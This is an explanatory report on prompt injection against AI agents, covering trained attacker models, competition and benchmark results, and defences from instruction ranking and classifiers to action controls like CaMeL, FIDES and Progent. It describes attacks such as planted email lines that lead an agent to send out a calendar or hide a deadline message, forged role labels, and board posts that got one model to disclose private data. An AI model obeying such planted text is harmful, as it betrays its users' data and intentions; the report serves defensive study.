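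AI companies train attacker models too. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train one to attack its browser agent, Atlas, because a harmful result such as a bank transfer takes many steps and the outcome is clear only at the end. A later OpenAI system, GPT-Red, also uses its trained attacker to improve the defending model. Kurakin and colleagues point out that trained attackers tend to produce similar attacks. A defender who tests with only one of them may miss whole kinds of attack.

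### What hundreds of people found

Human attackers are expensive, but they can invent approaches that no search program has tried. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack an agent for prize money. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an earlier competition in which participants broke every agent and produced about 60,000 violations, or one for every 25 chats.

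*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with a stricter definition of success. The agent had to take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. That is close to the earlier rate, but we can't infer a trend from the two rates because the models, scenarios and rules had all changed.

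Participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. All of these models now have successors. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools through text (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

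About 60 of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, a rate of 0.5%, and those successes were spread over 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37. The rate per attempt indicates how likely an average participant's next attempt is to succeed. The share of scenarios is a better guide to whether a determined group would eventually get in, which is closer to what a defender wants to know. Successes also accumulated at a roughly steady pace for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

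Ability was unevenly distributed among the participants. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models, and four of the groups each had a single author. The most widely effective group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An average over hundreds of participants is therefore a poor measure of the few who could write such an attack, and a criminal market would let many people use one good attacker's work.

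Dziemian and colleagues also collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but no attack that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. This suggests that attackers learn little from practising on a weak model that helps them against a strong one, while an attack developed on the strongest model will probably work on most others.

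Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and compared their results with those of a search program on a selection of scenarios and defences. The program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the participants because it combines the successes of many people and sets them against a single program. It also dates from 2025, and attack programs have changed more than human attackers since then.

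### Teams of agents as attackers

In November 2026 Kurakin and colleagues published a study in which a team of cooperating AI agents acted as the attacker. The team could make up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The goal in each scenario was a harmless tool call, and an attempt succeeded only if the defending model called the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments. The figures below are the share of scenarios that the defending model resisted, so a low number means a successful attacker.

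| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
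| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was both the best defender and the best attacker. The weaker Gemini models never beat it within 150 attempts, although Kurakin and colleagues report 99.1% instead of 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in a separate comparison. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in another 21 over the remaining 170 attempts.

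Those last two numbers suggest that an attacker who has failed 150 times still has reason to continue. If the chance of success per attempt had stayed constant, Argon would have resisted in about 74% of scenarios at the full budget (0.87^(320/150) ≈ 0.74), but it resisted in 66%. With only 100 scenarios, the gap between 74% and 66% could be chance, but the attack was not levelling off.

The three models at the bottom of the table have open weights, and all did badly even against the weakest attacker. A company that runs an agent on one of them without other defences should expect a persistent attacker to succeed.

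The models look weaker in this test than they would in a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the classifiers and other defences that Google puts around Gemini. The attacks also had harmless goals, which gave the models less reason to refuse than an attempt to steal money would.

Other features could make the measured attack success rate too low. The researchers scored only the model's next turn, so an agent that obeyed the planted instruction two steps later would have counted as resisting. An agent that followed the instruction but called the right tool with a wrong argument would also have counted as resisting.

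A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that attack success depends heavily on the test conditions. The attacker ran on GLM-5.3 and had 25 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases, which have harmful goals. The target was Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's surrounding defences switched on. The attack succeeded in six cases, or 7.5%. In the main test, with 150 attempts and those defences off, the same attacking model beat the same target in 89% of scenarios. The attempts, defences and goals all differed between the two tests, so their separate effects are unknown. Either rate could be misleading if applied to a real product.

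### Is attack or defence gaining?

Fixed attacks now rarely work on leading models, which is evidence that attacks have become harder. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In the original reruns, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

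However, the figure of under 1% comes from replaying old attacks. People adapted those attacks to the models of the time, but a replayed attack can't respond to a new model. Dziemian and colleagues also gave each AI company the attacks on its models to help it improve them, and later versions may have been trained on those attacks. The low rate shows that the companies have dealt with the attacks they know about. A new contest on current models would be better evidence about future attacks, and Gray Swan plans to hold one every quarter with new scenarios.

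In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues published *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which offers better evidence for the defence. They ran automated attacks on 80 AgentDojo cases. TAP succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and less than 5% of the time against GPT-5. A second method, which uses the target's internal calculations, succeeded about 24% of the time against Qwen3-4B. They then tried attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B against other models. Fewer than 2% worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, although one version reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

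GPT-5 looks less safe when an attacker can repeat the search for an attack. Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times. When they used TAP to look for a single attack that would work across many tasks, at least one attack succeeded in 30% of cases. Such a search took 2.4 hours on average, and a search aimed at one case took about 36 minutes, so time would not deter a serious attacker. But the attacks designed to work across many tasks always failed against GPT-5 in a workplace that had not been used in the search.

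Google DeepMind's table allows a more direct comparison because it includes the same models as both attacker and defender. With Gemini 3.8 Flash in both roles, the defender resisted in 73% of scenarios within 150 attempts. Upgrading only the attacker to Argon cut that share to 34%, while upgrading only the defender raised it to 100%. Upgrading both gave 87%, so on these figures the upgrade helped the defender more than the attacker.

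That is a fair point in favour of the defence, but it rests almost entirely on the improvement between two models. When each Gemini model is attacked by itself, resistance rises from 17% for 3.6 Flash to 82% for 3.7 Flash, followed by 73% and then 87%. With 100 scenarios, the gap between 82% and 87% could be chance. Kurakin and colleagues don't give results at 320 attempts for the weaker attackers, so the comparison can't be repeated at the larger budget. Google has also trained its models to resist injections since at least Gemini 2.5, while the study describes no special training for Argon as an attacker.

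A company that doesn't upgrade its agent gets no benefit from the better defenses of newer models. An agent built on Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attackers of its own generation in 73% of scenarios, but the same agent resisted attackers using the newer Argon in only 34%. This seems the most useful result in the study for planning, because a new model from any company can make earlier test results out of date.

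This relies on a forecast that attacks will improve as models become more capable in general. Hofer and colleagues found some support for it when they changed only the attacking model. All-purpose attacks against GPT-5 succeeded in 0.4% of runs when GPT-5-mini wrote them and in 4.7% when GPT-5 did. The success rate of attacks on single cases rose much less, from 2.8% to 4.5%. Safety training limited some attacking models, which sometimes refused the task or wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it.

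Kurakin and colleagues go further and suggest that skill at prompt injection tracks skill at other kinds of hacking. They compared five attacking models with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in software:

| Attacking model | ExploitBench score | Scenarios that Gemini 4 Argon resisted, 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.3% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.7% | 100% |
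| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 96.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 87.0% |

The order is roughly as predicted, but most of the effect comes from Argon. The improvement among the Gemini attackers is also uneven. Average resistance across all seven defenders was 42.1% against both 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, 38.7% against 3.8 Flash and 23.1% against Argon. The forecast is probably right about the direction, but we can't tell from one strong model how fast attacks will improve. General capability isn't the only route to a good attack either, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in 58% of cases.

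Resistance to attack does not rise with capability in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues compared 13 models' scores on a hard science test with the rate at which attacks on them succeeded, and found only a weak correlation (−0.31), which could easily be chance. Kimi K3, for example, was a slightly better attacker than Gemini 3.8 Flash but a much worse defender. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Kimi K3 resisted in 7% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73%. Developers apparently get a better attacker just by building a more capable model, but they have to work on resistance deliberately. The companies doing that work have stayed ahead of attackers so far, at least when attackers make a modest number of attempts, but that lead doesn't protect agents built on other models or on last year's.

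### What a real attacker lacks

Every success rate above comes from an attacker with advantages that a stranger sending an email would not have. Participants in Gray Swan's competition saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks and knew which tool call they were trying to cause. A real attacker would have to guess which tools an assistant has and what its user will ask. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes tests under harder conditions, where attackers must succeed across many conversations without knowing any of them. But one type of attacker in those tests received a probability score from the system it was attacking, which no email assistant would supply.

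Laboratory attackers can also retry the same situation as often as their budget allows. Most of Argon's successful attacks on itself took more than 150 attempts, all made against the defending model at the same point in the same task. A real attacker faces an inbox that changes from hour to hour, and might be blocked after sending 150 strange emails from one source. Kurakin and colleagues also ran their Gemini attackers without safety classifiers, which a criminal using the ordinary commercial service would have to get past.

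Operators can withhold some feedback from attackers. When an attacker running on Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the defending model's reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 73% to 61%. Operators should therefore hide an agent's reasoning from any outsiders it talks to.

Dziemian and colleagues' rates average over everyone who took part, including people who were bad at it, so a skilled person with the same knowledge could do much better. The rates are therefore not a reliable upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to attacks within a single turn, although Dziemian and colleagues regard them as one because participants knew so much.

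Real attackers also have advantages. They can spread an attack over many steps, which most of these tests don't allow. They can also choose among victims. An injection that works one time in a hundred when the assistant reads it would succeed about 100 times if it were sent to 10,000 users of the same assistant and nothing filtered it out. And if the assistant is a public product, an attacker can open an account and practise there with all the feedback a laboratory has. The attacker would still have to guess at the victim's mail and requests, but not at the model, its tools or its usual behaviour. A company's private agent is harder to copy, and attacks carried over from weak models have done poorly, which suggests that this gives some protection.

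For the assistant that books meetings from email, the estimate depends heavily on whether it can send mail on its own. If it can, an attacker who asks it to write to an outside address knows the attack worked when the message arrives, and can build on that. If it can only write drafts for the user to approve, the attacker usually gets no feedback. Removing the ability to send therefore blocks data theft and also cuts off the signal that an adaptive attack needs. The defender should still assume that the attacker has the best model on the market, and estimate how many messages from strangers the assistant would read before anyone noticed something wrong. If that number is in the hundreds, even Argon's results provide little reassurance.

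## Training the model to resist and screening what it reads

If an assistant will read hundreds of strangers' messages before anyone notices a problem, each message should have as little chance as possible of hijacking it. Model-level defences try to lower that chance by using training, prompting or a separate classifier to make the system recognise or ignore injected instructions. They leave the agent's tools unchanged. These defences range from a few lines added to the prompt to a training run on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest.

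### Marking untrusted text and ranking instructions

To mark Dana's email as untrusted, the surrounding software puts delimiters around it or a special character between its words, and the developer uses the system prompt to instruct the model to treat marked text as information rather than instructions. The developer can also repeat the user's request after the email, so that the model reads the request last. This adds a few tokens and works with any model, including one the developer can't retrain.

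The model can still ignore the marks, though, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat both techniques. A developer who tests only with old attacks will see almost none of these failures. In use, the failure appears as a tool call that the user's request doesn't explain.

Developers can train a model to give the labels more weight. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. It proposes training the model to prioritize the system prompt over the user, and the user over tool output, when their instructions conflict.

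Many injections don't obviously conflict with the user's instructions. A request in Dana's email for a copy of the user's calendar doesn't contradict anything the user said, so the ranking alone gives the model no reason to ignore it.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge* why the ranking is hard to teach. A model may break a high-ranked rule because it misjudged the ranking, or only because it is bad at following that kind of rule. It can also learn to refuse too much, since a model that refuses everything never obeys the wrong person. They built a training set to avoid these problems and used it to train GPT-5-Mini, generating new attacks during training. The average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, cutting failures by more than 60%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% and helpfulness improved on general safety tests, so the model had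 not just learned to refuse. The model also reached the top of an internal test of injections against agents, but that test was static, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who adapts.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once this ranking has taught a model to trust privileged labels, a wrong label does more damage. Attackers have forged role labels inside tool output for this reason. An agent's own software can also mislabel text, for example by copying a sentence from an email into the system prompt as a "user preference". A developer can find such errors by reading the full text that the software sends to the model and checking each label against where the text came from.

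Three ranks are also too few for many agents. Messages from Dana, from the user's manager and from a stranger all reach the meeting assistant as tool output, so they all get the same rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels and reports that no earlier published method went beyond three or four or considered how serious each violation was. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) reports that the main studies of ranking used only text, so they didn't cover instructions inside images.

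### Training on examples of attacks

StruQ and SecAlign, which appeared at security conferences in 2025, trained models on examples of the attacks. Kurakin and colleagues group them as attempts to keep instructions separate from data. StruQ, short for "structured queries", tries to give a language model the separation that parameterised queries gave databases. The software uses reserved markers to put the instruction and the data in separate sections, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. The developers then train the model on examples where the data contains a stray instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign shows the model two answers to each such example, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection, and trains it to prefer the first.

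Both methods require retraining the model, so a company that rents a closed model can't use them. They could also make an agent less useful, because a model that ignored every instruction in its data would leave Priya off the guest list. The protection also depended heavily on the type of attack. Meta SecAlign, a later version for agents, stopped nearly all fixed attacks but almost none of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive ones. A large gap between a model's resistance to familiar attacks and to new ones is a sign that it has learned little more than what the training examples looked like.

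Google tried to close that gap with Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a programme that tests the models against adaptive attacks. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks, which roughly halved TAP's success rate in the email scenario. Google DeepMind reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

That was real progress for a model that had almost always failed, but it still failed more than half the time, too often for anyone to rely on it. The testing method remains more useful than the score. Google measured the defence with attacks designed to beat it, and the results gave Google new training material.

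### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

A fixed collection of attacks gets easier as the model learns it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced the collection with a model trained to write prompt injections. The model, also called GPT-Red, learns through self-play, in which attacker and defenders train against each other and improve together.

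In each round, the software interrupts a defending model partway through an ordinary task and lets the attacker change one piece of untrusted content, such as the body of an email. The attacker can try out versions before submitting one. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender then continues its task. The attacker gets a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender gets one for resisting and finishing the user's task, so refusing to work is not a good strategy. Training then updates both sides before the next round.

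In smaller controlled experiments by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker found a new kind of attack, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Defenders trained against this attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against an attacker that didn't learn. When the attacker faced only one defender, it often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so the full run used many defenders.

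OpenAI then added attacks generated by GPT-Red to the training of GPT-5.6, a model released in 2026. To find out whether the gain went beyond those attacks, the researchers held some material back:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Training had used only the weaker half | Resisted more than 50% |
| New sets of tasks, and all agentic coding tasks | The tasks, and for coding the whole field | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% across all the held-back material |
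| GPT-Red attacking afresh in scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 competition | The scenarios | Attacks succeeded in under 4% of attempts |
| Replayed attacks by people in that competition | The attacks and their authors | No attack succeeded |

The gain carried over, but unevenly. The perfect score came from replaying attacks that people had written for 2025 models. GPT-5.6 still failed often against the hardest held-back attacks, though Wallace and colleagues chose those attacks for their strength. Scoring errors in the tests also kept some results below 100%.

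The largest improvement was against text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which exploits the role confusion Ye and colleagues measured. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, in a test of direct injection, where the attack is in the user's message. GPT-5.1 had learned to rank instructions but had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. It is also several versions older, and OpenAI had been using earlier forms of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from self-play without comparing GPT-5.6 to a copy trained the same way but without GPT-Red.

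Three of the four tests in the table used attacks by GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training material, so results from other attackers matter more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that GPT-5.6 did well against attacks typed into the chat and worse against those that came through tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the GPT-5.6 family. In one, Gray Swan's newer attacks succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time with 15 attempts per scenario. This is compatible with the figure of under 4%, since a constant chance of about 2% per attempt would reach 27% after 15 attempts.

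The other test is more worrying. OpenAI gave the model a browsing task with no internet connection but access to a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged it to take actions such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in everyday use. But the result shows that a model can resist nearly every hostile email in one test and still obey planted text in an unfamiliar setting. The newer GPT-6 Astra never followed the posts.

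Almost no one who deploys an agent can run self-play on this scale, because training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals but give no figure, so customers have to measure these on their own tasks. Each attack on an agent changed a single tool response or a few files. GPT-Red also had less practice with images and with attacks over several turns, so a good score is weak evidence that a model resists slow-burn manipulation.

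### Classifiers that scan incoming text

A company that can't train its model can still screen what the model reads. An injection classifier is a separate, usually small model that examines an email or web page and estimates whether it contains hostile instructions. Software then removes the text, blocks it or warns the user. Google used such classifiers with Gemini 2.5, along with other safeguards such as removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm certain actions. When a new attack appears, an operator can update the classifier without changing the agent's model.

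The main drawback of screening is false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. Khodayari and colleagues found about eight injected pages per million on the open web, so in a million pages this classifier would catch about seven of the eight and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of hostile messages may be much higher in some inboxes, but as long as attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

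Injections are harder to detect in email because ordinary messages are full of requests. A classifier given only the message has no information about whether the user wants a report sent to the address in it. Even if it does well on text that looks like an attack, it may often miss an ordinary-looking request that is harmful only because of who made it.

Users notice false alarms and complain that information is missing, but missed attacks go unnoticed because the classifier has recorded the text as clean. The four classifiers that Nasr and colleagues attacked missed most adaptive attacks, so a log with no alarms is poor evidence that nobody has attempted an attack. Classifiers also need regular updates. Google employs specialised teams to attack its own products and catalogues what they find, and a company that buys a classifier should ask its supplier how often it is updated with new attacks.

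Imperfect safeguards can still help a trained model. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been replaced. In one of the settings Anthropic tested, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% even with them.

### What the laboratories report for current models

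Companies test their models in different ways, so the figures below can't show which model is safest. The OpenAI results are for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 and followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. Kurakin and colleagues cite the figure for replayed attacks on Gemini from Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Attacks | Attempts counted | Outside safeguards | Attack success rate |
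|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, planted in third-party content | Average per attempt | Unspecified | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Recent Gemini models | Replayed attacks from Gray Swan's competition | Unspecified | Unspecified | Under 1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive attacks by a team of AI agents | 320 per scenario | Off | 34% |

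The two rows for GPT-6 Astra differ by a factor of 40, and those for Gemini by more than 30. Someone who saw only the first row for each company could think the problem was nearly gone. The rows differ in the attacks used, the number of attempts, and how the results were counted. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would be about 0.6% per attempt, so counting over 15 attempts explains much of the gap for Astra.

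Comparisons within a single test are safer. In OpenAI's own test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This is better evidence of real improvement because an outside company supplied the attacks. OpenAI also reports 99.99% on direct attacks, but those come from users trying to override the operator, so the figure has little bearing on hostile email.

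Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. It also described Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as broadly comparable to two earlier Claude models in overall vulnerability to malicious attacks on agents. Both models have since been updated twice. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, with extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card has a section on prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Because Mythos 5's record doesn't carry over to a later model, a buyer should take the rate for Fable 5.2 from that section and check how many attempts and which safeguards it is based on.

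### Can training solve the problem?

Those who doubt that training can solve the problem point to how the models work. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Fogel argues that because instructions and data reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, training can make the model more likely to respect the boundary between them, but nothing enforces it. Fogel therefore recommends that defenders focus on limiting what a compromised agent can do.

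This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee. But it doesn't show how often a well-trained model will fail, because it applies equally to a model that fails half the time and one that fails once in a million attempts.

The case for training rests on those rates, which have fallen quickly in OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests. Even so, Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". OpenAI hopes only that the defence will keep pace, with each robust model helping to train a better attacker, which will then help train a more robust model.

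If models have a limited stock of weaknesses that enough searching would use up, self-play should eventually find nearly all of them. The evidence so far suggests they don't. In OpenAI's experiments, the attacker kept finding new approaches after the defender had learned the old ones, and in Google DeepMind's study, the attacks on Argon hadn't levelled off. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that effective defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone. Neither study ran long enough to show that the supply of weaknesses is endless, but a motivated attacker can get through even if it is finite.

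Lowering the success rate is worthwhile even if some attacks still get through. At OpenAI's earlier rate, about 38 of every 1,000 hostile messages would succeed, and at the newer rate about two would. OpenAI measured these rates against its own attacker, so the rates for real email could be quite different, but an 18-fold reduction matters to the people it would protect. Google argues that hardening also pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to spot or take more resources. An attacker who needs hundreds of messages to get one success gives filters and staff hundreds of chances to notice, and the crude text that researchers keep finding on web pages is no longer worth planting.

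A resistant model also makes other defences more effective. Suppose two hostile messages in 1,000 get past the model, and a separate rule stops 95% of the harmful tool calls that follow. If the model and the rule failed independently, about one message in 10,000 would do harm. Two model-level defences are less likely to fail independently, because wording that gets past a classifier may also get past the agent. A rule about where the agent may send email doesn't depend on the message's wording.

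The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. Two failures in 1,000 might be tolerable for an assistant that only drafts replies and proposes meetings, but not for one that can pay invoices, because a single message could empty the account.

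## Limiting what the agent can do, whatever it has been told

An agent that can pay invoices needs a limit that holds even if a hostile message fools the model. Action controls, which are rules enforced by ordinary software outside the model, provide that limit by deciding which tool calls may run. The model can only propose a tool call, and the software won't run one that breaks a rule.

Narisetty and colleagues trace these controls to two ideas from 1970s security engineering. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions that its current job needs. An assistant booking one meeting doesn't need to delete mail or open web pages, so the software can withhold those tools until a job requires them. A reference monitor is a checkpoint that every request has to pass. It works only if nothing can bypass or tamper with it, and it should be small enough to verify. In an agent, the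 checkpoint belongs between the model and its tools. Software can check a call's tool name and arguments against a rule much more reliably than it can judge the wording of an email.

### Booking one meeting under three designs

For example, the assistant booking Dana's meeting with Priya for Thursday at ten might read an email from Dana that contains the planted instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside address.

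The first design, CaMeL, fixes the plan before any model reads the email. Debenedetti and Tramèr, who also helped create AgentDojo, published it with colleagues in 2025, building on a two-model pattern that Willison had proposed in 2023. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, which here would search the mailbox, extract the time and guests from Dana's email, and create a calendar entry. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and does the extraction. The planted line can't add a step that sends the calendar, because the program is already written and the quarantined model can't give the privileged one instructions.

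The planted line could still corrupt a value. If it made the quarantined model add the attacker's address to the guest list, the fixed plan would send the attacker an invitation. CaMeL therefore tracks each value's provenance, meaning where it came from and how far that source is trusted. Each value carries a list of its sources and of the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a short piece of code checks the tool, its arguments and these records, then allows or denies the call. In a similar case in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents, the program fixes a message's subject and body, so planted text can't change them. The recipient's address comes from an untrusted email, so it keeps its untrusted label until the check.

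Priya's address would carry the same label because it came from the same email. The records show where an address came from but not whether the user wants to invite its owner. The developer has to write a rule for that, such as allowing guests from the user's address book and asking the user about anyone else.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. Every piece of data has one label for trust and another for secrecy. Anything derived from two pieces of data, x and y, is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

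readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two. The software allows an action with real consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. It allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data.

Applied strictly, the first rule would stop the assistant from doing much after it had read one email. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text with a placeholder, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the text itself. The planner can also have a separate model, without tools, answer a question about the hidden text in a fixed format. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the assistant to check the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The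 planner only needs a yes or no. That answer is still untrusted, but it is too short to contain an instruction, so a developer may choose to let the assistant create an event based on it. An attacker could then cause an unwanted calendar entry but couldn't make the assistant forward a file.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and put a list of permissions in front of its tools. A language model writes the list from the user's request. For Dana's meeting, it might allow a search for Dana's mail and the creation of a calendar entry, and the software would block everything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new list. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the tool calls allowed by the old list, A(P), with those allowed by the new one, A(P′). The new list takes effect automatically only if it permits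 nothing new:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Once the assistant has read the email, the list could shrink to allow only an entry for Thursday at ten. If the planted line led the model to add permission to send mail, the solver would classify the new list as an expansion, which needs approval.

Progent checks the tool's name and argument values but does not track where the values came from, so a list that allowed any guest would let the attacker's address through. Progent's advantage is that a developer can add it to an existing agent.

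| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent chooses its steps | Before any model reads untrusted text | As it goes, with untrusted text hidden from the planner | As it goes, with untrusted text in view |
| What the software checks | Sources and permitted readers of each argument | Trust and secrecy labels of the call and its arguments | Tool name and argument values |
| Who sets the rules | Developer | Developer | A language model for each task, plus any fixed rules from people |
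| Change to an existing agent | Rewrite it | Replace its planner | Insert a check before its tools |

### What the controls cost

All three designs stop nearly all fixed attacks. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o as the agent and a single fixed attack per case, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the software approved every expansion automatically. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

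Costa and colleagues ran another of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, also on GPT-4o, and counted 152 successes against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text without checking tool calls reduced that to 21, and adding the checks reduced it to zero. They corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand because it counted some blocked calls as successful attacks. Hiding the text wasn't enough on its own because the planner could still choose to open a placeholder and act on what it read.

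The checks also block legitimate work. An agent with no checks completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four AgentDojo workplaces, compared with 50% for FIDES with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent running under the same checks. Some of the drop from 84% to 50% is intended, since many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Some of it came from GPT-4o's mistakes with placeholders, and a stronger model made fewer. With the checks off, FIDES running on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent.

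Studies differ greatly on how much CaMeL reduces task completion and increases token use. Its designers, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, found that it solves 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and uses a little under three times as many tokens. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of about 20% in task completion and five times as many tokens. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that the share of tasks completed fell by between 25 percentage points (GPT-5.4-mini) and 51 (DeepSeek-v4-Flash).

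Part of the difference probably arises because Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks, where the agent can plan nearly everything in advance. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of the office tasks require steps that depend on what the agent reads, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in Slack. The choice of model also matters. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the performance loss will shrink as models get better at writing programs and planning, although DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which did best of the five models without CaMeL, lost the most with it.

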